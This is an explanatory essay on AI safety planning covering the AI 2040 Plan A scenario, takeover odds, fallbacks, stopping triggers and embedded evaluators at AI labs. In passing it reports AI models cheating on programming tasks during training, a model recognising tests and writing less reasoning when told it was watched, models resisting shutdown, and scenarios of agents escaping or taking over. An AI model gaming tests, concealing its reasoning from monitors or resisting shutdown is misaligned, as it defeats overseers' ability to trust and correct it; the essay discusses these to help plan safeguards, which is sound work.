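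Scott Alexander, who contributed to the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team deliberately made the large assumption that America makes only good choices. Other countries in the story pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The team argues that China would accept the plan because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The team also assumes that inspectors can locate nearly all the world's AI chips. This is more plausible than tracking software because only a few factories make the chips and most chips are in huge data centres.

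Some things go wrong even in this favourable story. About 1% of chip sales can't be traced to a final location, and inspectors find only half of those chips by satellite. After 2035, the argument that guarded data centres can contain the AI systems begins to weaken. The team writes that the plan works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) notes that the team also considers versions in which China cheats aggressively or regulators approve a flawed safety case. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the team worries most about a harmful AI design that gets past every safeguard.

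### The odds behind the story

Unlike most scenario writers, the team published probabilities alongside its story. The table shows the range of members' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. It also shows how likely one member, Eli Lifland, thinks we are to avoid an AI takeover under each plan. Ryan Greenblatt is also on the team, but the letters for the plans don't exactly match those in his earlier list.

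| Plan | What happens | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses its lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | US regulation buys some time | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

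Weighting Lifland's estimates by the midpoint of each range gives about a 39% chance of avoiding a takeover, leaving aside the tenth or so of futures that fit none of these plans. The figure is rough because it combines several people's judgments and Lifland has little confidence in his exact numbers. But it shows how little a story's ending can reveal about what its writers expect, since *AI 2040* ends well even though its writers' estimates imply that a takeover is more likely than not.

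Other statements by the team differ somewhat. Kokotajlo gave a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The programme's summary puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, which may be higher because the wording is broader.

A story in which the deal fails is missing. In a reply below Zvi's post, a commenter speaking for the team put the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%. If that estimate and Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding a takeover are both right, then even if people always avoided a takeover when the deal held, they would have to avoid one at least 44% of the time when it didn't ((0.72 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). A scenario that began with the deal's collapse in, say, 2034 would test whether that is realistic.

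### What critics say the story leaves out

The most important criticism is Friedman's argument in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a story can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He thinks the deal attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Having inspectors who can check whether a country is keeping its promises doesn't make those promises acceptable. He would start with narrow agreements, such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for particular dangers.

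Friedman is right that *AI 2040* doesn't test whether America would adopt the plan. The team's low odds partly account for this. But *AI 2040* also assumes wise American leadership in the years after the deal, when a new president might want to leave it. The deal would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, so American withdrawal deserves a scenario as much as Chinese cheating does.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the story also doesn't explain why a government frightened enough to make this deal wouldn't simply take over the AI companies.

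Some critics accept the deal but doubt its safeguards. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of computer chips "dry tinder", because companies could use the chips to develop superintelligence faster than before if the deal collapsed. The team would address this risk by building new data centres where the rival country could easily force their destruction. Friedman replies that this exposure might tempt a country to strike first, or to destroy its own data centres during a false alarm.

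*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that openness doesn't settle which kinds of training to ban. In the story, the countries with the most bargaining power decide that. Another critic, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, fears that published research will lead to an AI method so efficient that it doesn't need a large data centre, which inspectors could check. Kokotajlo answered that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules.

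*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls for more on what happens if AI improves more slowly than expected, and on how to reward safety research. Zvi reports a complaint by Richard Ngo, who advised the Plan A team, that readers can't tell which events the team wants and which it included for realism. The team has since published a guide to that distinction.

The team was still reconsidering its plan after writing the story. In August it suggested that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and then seek a deal with China, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

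### A tabletop exercise

Someone writing a scenario alone has to guess how every government and company will respond. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments and companies and make their decisions. The AI Futures Project finds that this makes its scenarios more realistic, because each player pursues the goals of one role and looks for ways around the others' plans.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In this exercise, teams play governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years. They choose policies and research, negotiate with each other and respond to crises, and the facilitators decide the consequences.

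Races between the teams tended to make the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its lead if others stole its work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game completely. These findings raise questions for a plan such as Plan A, including who would respond to a suspected violation and how quickly.

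The 43 games don't show how often real agreements would fail. The designers decided which technologies were possible, and the facilitators judged what followed from each move, so their beliefs affected every game. Repeating a game shows how much the outcome depends on the players, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption in the rules. The players also had less to lose than a real president or chief executive. The report is based on what facilitators noticed, and they may have remembered dramatic games better than dull ones.

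A developer could get firmer evidence from an exercise by testing its own procedures. For example, it could tell staff on a Saturday night that an agent had escaped, then time how long they took to reach someone with the authority to shut it down. This would measure how the company actually responds, which a discussion of future governments cannot do.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable. For any events A and B,

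P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future that contains both events also contains A. People often judge the other way. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations.

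The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although an invasion is only one of the ways relations could break down. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but the two groups' averages can't both be right.

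Scenario writers have to add details to find the weak points in a plan, but those details also make the story feel more probable than it is. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger in its own work.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% did. A planner could similarly imagine 100 futures in which a developer follows its plan, and estimate in how many of them somebody steals a dangerous model. The planner could then estimate in how many of those the thief loses control of the model, a number that can't be larger than the first.

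### Causes that nobody listed

A story can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 1,000 failures belonged to each branch. Other people saw a version with three of the six main branches missing. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher by enough to cover the missing branches, but they were not.

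| Branches shown | Share that "other problems" should have received | Share that people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| All | — | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism missing | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine faults missing | 61% | 23% |

When a diagram of the possible causes of car failure left out some branches, people noticed only a small part of what was missing, and experienced car mechanics made the same mistake. People also attributed a larger total share of failures to a branch when it was split in two. A planner who describes cyberattacks in five entries and staff shortages in one may therefore overrate cyberattacks.

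The "should" column is based on estimates from people who saw the full diagram, not on repair records, so it can show that people's estimates were inconsistent but not that they were wrong about cars. Some people may also have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes. But readers of a developer's risk report may trust the developer in the same way, and nobody has a complete diagram of how AI could fail.

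### Using scenarios in a safety plan

Planners who write several scenarios are less likely to fixate on one. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, Britain's Government Office for Science built five scenarios from six major uncertainties. It left out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what changes. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

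Scenarios for a single safety plan are most useful when they vary what the plan depends on, such as how fast AI improves, whether competitors cooperate and whether the main method works. Planners can start with safeguards that help in every scenario. If a safeguard helps only when competitors cooperate, planners should also estimate how likely that cooperation is. Planners choosing between plans need to describe how each would unfold in the same detail. The AI Futures Project wants other researchers to do this for the alternatives to Plan A.

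Any estimate based on scenarios also needs an explicit share for causes that nobody has listed. The rocket records discussed earlier give a rough idea of its size. If the true risk of a new system is twice the calculated risk, unlisted causes make up half the total, and if it is five times as high, they make up 80%. A planner whose listed causes add up to an 8% chance of failure would report a total of 16% to 40%. People in the car experiment would probably have added only a percentage point or two for unlisted causes.

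As with a pre-mortem, the planner should estimate the chance of failure beforehand and revise it only if the story reveals a specific fault. It also helps to mark which steps in the story are essential. The chance that a company called OpenBrain loses control of its AI in a particular month is close to zero, but the chance that some company loses control in some month could be much higher. The planner needs to estimate the combined probability of all futures that share the essential steps, whatever their other details.

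## Fallbacks, triggers and stopping rules

A planner who has estimated the chance of failure can use the figure to decide how much a fallback is worth. If the main plan fails 30% of the time, and the fallback then works 40% of the time, both fail in 18% of cases (0.3 × 0.6). But suppose both rest on the same assumptions, so that whatever defeats the plan usually defeats the fallback too. If the fallback then works only 10% of the time, both fail in 27% of cases. In general,

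P(both fail) = f × (1 − w)

where f is the chance that the main plan fails, and w is the chance that the fallback works once the plan has failed.

People easily overestimate w, the chance that the fallback works if the main plan fails, because they ask how good the fallback is in general. A fallback that would work in 40% of all futures can have a w of only 10% if it would work in 53% of the futures where the main plan succeeds and nobody needs it. A fallback should therefore rest on different assumptions from the main plan, even if that makes it weaker overall. One that would work in only 20% of futures, but is equally likely to work whether the main plan succeeds or fails, would cut total failure to 24%.

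A fallback also takes people and money from the main plan. If w is 40%, the fallback is worth preparing unless doing so raises the main plan's chance of failure from 30% to more than 50%. If w is 10%, the limit is 33%, so diverting even a few staff could cancel the benefit. The fallback also helps only if somebody notices in time that the main plan has failed. If the chance of noticing in time is 50%, a fallback with a w of 40% reduces the chance of total failure to 24%, not 18%.

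Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to develop the more expensive alternatives.

### Expecting to fail and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a plan in which early failures are normal. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers audit a model several times during training with many methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, then release it and keep monitoring. If they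 keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems out of reach.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found them cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The proposal depends on developers noticing a misaligned model before it does harm they can't undo. The essay argues that about half a dozen good detection methods should be enough for AI near the level of human experts, because a model would have to evade all of them at once, but that they probably won't be enough for systems far beyond human ability.

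80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. A model's awareness of being observed could therefore undermine several of the bumpers at once.

Repeated attempts also carry a danger of their own. Suppose that in an easy world half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, and in a hard world only a tenth do. Aligned models always pass the audits, and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

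- easy world: 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 9%
- hard world: 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

The same clean audit is far less reassuring in the hard world. The developer can use the number of failed attempts to help judge which world it is in. Five failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time in the hard world and 2% in the easy one. After them, a developer who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should be 95% sure it is in the hard one.

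This example assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. In practice, developers learn from each failure, which helps, but they also gradually select for models that can get past the audits, a risk the essay acknowledges. The essay suggests that thousands of attempts might be safe with excellent and varied audits, while a handful could be too many with only two or three audits. It doesn't specify how many failures should make a developer change plans. A developer could choose that number before the first attempt, when there is less pressure to allow one more.

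### Spreading effort across easy and hard cases

The bumpers proposal is mainly for cases where alignment is difficult but possible. In a 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic said it did not know how hard alignment would be, so it would spread its research across easy, intermediate and very hard cases. If the problem turned out to be close to unsolvable, the company saw its job as gathering evidence of this and warning the world.

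How to divide the effort depends on how likely each case is and how much the work would help there. Suppose that better audits would cut the chance of failure from 50% to 30% in intermediate cases, and that the same money spent on entirely new methods would cut it from 95% to 90% in very hard ones. A planner who thinks an intermediate case is 40% likely and a very hard one 30% likely should expect the audits to reduce total risk by 8 percentage points and the new methods by 1.5. For a second planner, who puts those probabilities at 20% and 70%, the reductions are 4 points and 3.5. The second planner has good reason to fund both, particularly if the first researchers hired for each kind of work achieve more than the last.

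Holden Karnofsky has argued for a "playbook" instead of a plan. He thinks a plan suits situations where people will certainly fail unless they reach several specific goals. He believes the world has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety work grows no further, so he prefers a set of actions that each improve the odds. His four actions are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, running a successful but careful AI company, and protecting models from theft. Each would help a little or a lot, depending on how well it went, even if the other three went badly.

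Unlike a chain of eight necessary conditions, a playbook can survive the failure of any one part. But the parts aren't fully independent. A careful company loses its lead if somebody steals its models, and it may abandon a safety standard to keep up with competitors. Karnofsky considers running an AI company the riskiest of the four parts, and he has a personal interest in the question because his wife is president of Anthropic. A playbook also makes failure harder to recognise. When every action helps a little, it is never obvious when to conclude that the whole approach isn't working, so each part needs its own test of success.

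### Four strategies for governments

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* asks companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and suggests that governments require plans for several speeds of AI progress. It considers MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) the broadest plan anyone has published. That report compares four courses the world could take and rates each on four dangers, including lock-in, in which harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

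| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

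These ratings are the judgments of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, whose institute already favoured a halt. The first row describes what would happen if countries managed to agree on one. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult, would delay AI's benefits, and is not a complete strategy, since researchers might need decades to learn how to proceed safely.

Their most useful idea for a planner is to separate the ability to halt dangerous AI work from the decision to halt it. They call the ability an Off Switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to monitor this work and stop it. People who disagree about whether to stop now could still agree to build one. It would also be a good fallback for alignment research, because it could work even if every alignment method failed.

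The Off Switch is less independent of the other courses. It relies heavily on control of specialised computer chips, and threats of sabotage also work best while advanced AI needs many thousands of chips in places that other countries can see. If researchers found a way to train dangerous AI on a few hundred chips, both approaches would become much weaker. A government that prepared one as a fallback for the other would have less protection than it thought.

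### Christiano's backup research

Paul Christiano's work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a fallback, and unusually, he has published an estimate of how likely it is to be needed. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

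Christiano argues that most current research wouldn't provide a fallback in that case. Many researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour, but if capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, that work could all fail together. Monitoring could fail once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when somebody points it out. Tests might detect the problem without offering a way to fix it. He expects these methods to still give people extra months or years, but in conditions so chaotic that they would struggle to develop a new approach from scratch, so he wants to do some of the thinking now.

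ARC is looking for mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, which developers could use to predict how a model would act in new situations and to correct its training. Christiano is fairly confident that such explanations exist, but thinks the odds are less than even that finding them is practical. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports a similar figure from October 2026, "closer to 10 percent than 50 percent".

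He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%. As a rough upper bound, if existing methods fail in 25% of futures and ARC then succeeds in 10% of those, its work could prevent a takeover in 2.5% of all futures. His estimate of 0.4 percentage points is much lower, which is reasonable because some of those futures might avoid a takeover anyway, and somebody else might find the same explanations later. A 0.4-point reduction would still be a very good result for a small research group.

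Christiano also gives a strong argument against his own project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. A new theory would do little to prevent that, but using current methods more carefully would help. A planner who shares his odds should therefore treat ARC's research as a supplement to that work.

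### What makes a trigger work

A planner needs a trigger for switching to the fallback. The trigger should be observable, have a date, be assigned to someone who can act on it, and have consequences if ignored. These criteria come from cases like those in earlier sections, since nobody appears to have tested them in an experiment. The examples below are invented.

| Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|
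| "We will change plans if alignment proves too hard." | If five versions in a row fail an audit for the same reason, the head of alignment stops training that day. Only the board can restart it. |
| "We will be careful if our tests become unreliable." | If on 1 March the newest model recognises more than 20% of our tests, the safety director delays its release until outside evaluators accept new ones. |
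| "We will review the research if it falls behind." | If no outside team has reproduced the result by 30 June, the research director moves half the staff to the fallback on 1 July and publishes the reason. |

The trigger for a fallback has to be an observable event that is much more common when the plan is failing than when it is working. Suppose the plan has a 30% chance of failure, and a warning sign appears in 80% of failing plans and 20% of successful ones. Seeing the sign raises the chance of failure to 63%, and not seeing it lowers the chance to 10%. A sign that appears in 60% of failing plans and 50% of successful ones would raise the chance only to 34%, which would hardly justify changing the plan.

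Someone also has to be checking for problems at the stage of development when they arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies scheming in AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the deeper evaluations it recommends, but the timing of the incident supports the conclusion.

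A trigger should have a date that leaves enough time for the fallback. If dangerous capabilities could arrive in December and the fallback takes six months, a review in September comes too late. Setting a date also makes a lack of results by then count as evidence that the plan is failing. Christiano says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance the group will find out within 6 to 12 months. He could turn this into a trigger by naming the result he expects to see by then.

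Someone needs to be responsible and have the authority to stop the work without first persuading whoever is in charge of the product. In the AI monitor scenario, nobody had that authority.

The simplest way to make a stopping rule hard to ignore is to make stopping the default, so that somebody has to sign a public explanation to continue. The Astra tests show what can happen without such a rule. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Inconclusive tests don't prove that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI had already paused its largest training run to improve security. But if a company decides what inconclusive results mean only after seeing them, it will be deciding when a release is close and delay is most expensive.

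### Who makes a developer keep its word

A company that writes its own trigger can also delete it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Competition makes this tempting, because rivals may win customers, investors and researchers every week that the company waits. Even the bumpers essay says that how thoroughly a developer investigates a warning sign should depend partly on whether competitors are already taking greater risks. That may be sensible, but it weakens the trigger as competition intensifies.

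One remedy is to let outsiders watch. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes six people with company computers, office space and internal tools. Staff can talk to them much as to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

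METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few narrow categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. That comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

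METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Others at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

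OpenAI began a more limited programme a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They aim to find out whether training encourages models to undermine their own safeguards, whether models do so in tests or in use inside the company, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

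Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with someone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

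Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, however, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection, because readers would at least know which conclusions to treat with suspicion.

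These evaluators can make a trigger harder to ignore by reporting that a company has passed it. The published terms let them inspect and report, but give them no power to stop a training run. Both programmes are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which the leading developers agreed to outside audits.

Law could penalize developers for ignoring a trigger. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these claims yet. Lawsuits can discourage carelessness, but they come after the harm, so they can't serve as a fallback against an irreversible disaster. A law that required developers to stop at a named trigger, and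 gave an official the power to enforce it, would fill that gap.

### When the odds should stop a project

In other dangerous industries, regulators set a maximum level of risk for a project. US guidance for certifying airliners, for instance, says that any one kind of catastrophic failure should be no more likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is about 3 in a million per year. The table compares this with figures from earlier sections.

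| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of one kind in an airliner, highest acceptable level | about 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Core damage in a nuclear reactor of a common design, as calculated | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss of control of AI, the limit that Stuart Russell wants | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| AI kills all humans, Evan Hubinger's estimate spread evenly over a decade | more than 1 in 100 |
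| AI takeover within a year, Christiano's estimate | nearer 1 in 10 than 1 in 100 |

Hubinger's estimate is about a million times Russell's limit. The comparison isn't exact, because Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment about all the world's AI projects, while the aviation standard applies to one aircraft. But even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Russell's limit. An airliner crash or a damaged reactor would also kill far fewer people than the event Hubinger has in mind.

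No developer could currently show that it meets a limit of one in a hundred million, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be much larger than that. Applying the limit today would therefore amount to a ban until the science improved. Barnett and Scher accept this conclusion and want a halt to last until researchers are justifiably confident that work can resume without catastrophic risk.

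Someone who rejects a fixed limit can instead stop when continuing is more dangerous than the best alternative. The weakness of this rule is that the people who want to continue are usually the ones who estimate the danger of the alternatives. A developer could guard against this by writing down, before a project starts, what risk estimate would make it stop and what it would do if its experts could no longer estimate the risk.

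### If only one developer stops

The usual argument against stopping is that less careful developers would carry on. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, who favours slowing down, agrees that holding back also has dangers when other people, companies and countries are using powerful AI.

But a careful developer that continues doesn't automatically replace its rivals. Suppose its own work carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work carries 30%, and the two risks are independent. If it stops, the total risk is 30%. If it continues and its rivals do too, the total is 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). To justify continuing on safety grounds, it would have to cut its rivals' risk from 30% to 12.5%, for example by sharing better safeguards or persuading governments to regulate. Continuing might instead raise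 their risk by making them hurry.

Every developer can also use the same argument, and each might honestly believe that it is making the world safer. If five developers each carry a 20% risk, and each continues because the other four will, the total risk is 67%, assuming their failures are independent. It would be lower if they tended to fail for the same reasons, but never below 20%.

The argument against stopping is strongest when rivals would definitely continue and the careful developer could use its lead to protect people. It is weaker if stopping might persuade rivals to stop too. In the first example, a one-in-three chance that all the rivals followed would reduce the risk after stopping from 30% to 20%. A developer can improve that chance by promising to stop if named competitors do the same, and by allowing inspectors to check. It loses little by doing this if the competitors refuse.

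80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while people keep using existing ones. According to Zvi, Christiano recommends pausing research on more capable AI methods until security and alignment are ready. One reason is that he doubts companies could safely stop later with today's security. Christiano and Wiblin describe the aim as gaining the ability to "hit the brakes later when it counts". A planner whose stopping rule depends on good security should therefore also treat the date when that security will be ready as a trigger.

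### Whether admitting the odds does harm

The available examples mostly suggest that publishing a high chance of failure doesn't discourage staff or drive away funders, though leaders may worry that it will, and there seems to be no direct study of this in AI safety. In a hiring post, Christiano told potential recruits that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its main goals. He argued that the work was a good gamble because if every safety project of similar size were as promising, some would succeed and greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI admitted that its Superalignment project might fail, but the team's trouble came from a lack of computing power, not from that admission.

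These cases are weak evidence. Christiano is famous in his field, and people who join a project with a 10% chance of success may be unusually comfortable with long odds. Nobody knows who read the post and decided not to apply. The pre-mortem experiment with Army cadets adds a little support, since imagining failure didn't harm their performance, but a team that spends three years expecting to fail could react differently.

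Being candid about the chance of failure may be riskier for a company than for a research group. A developer facing lawsuits over past incidents has a reason not to write down a 20% chance of failure, because a plaintiff could quote it. It might respond by making no estimate at all, which would be worse for safety than keeping one private. As a partial solution, the developer could share its estimates and the reasons for them with embedded evaluators, who could report whether the company had acted on those estimates.

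How a leader presents the odds probably matters as well. Staff who hear "This has a 30% chance of failing, mostly because the monitor may not be ready, and here is what we will do if it isn't" have a problem to work on, which "This will probably fail" doesn't give them. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing job applicants or funders the same project with and without its odds of failure and its fallback, then comparing how many want to take part.
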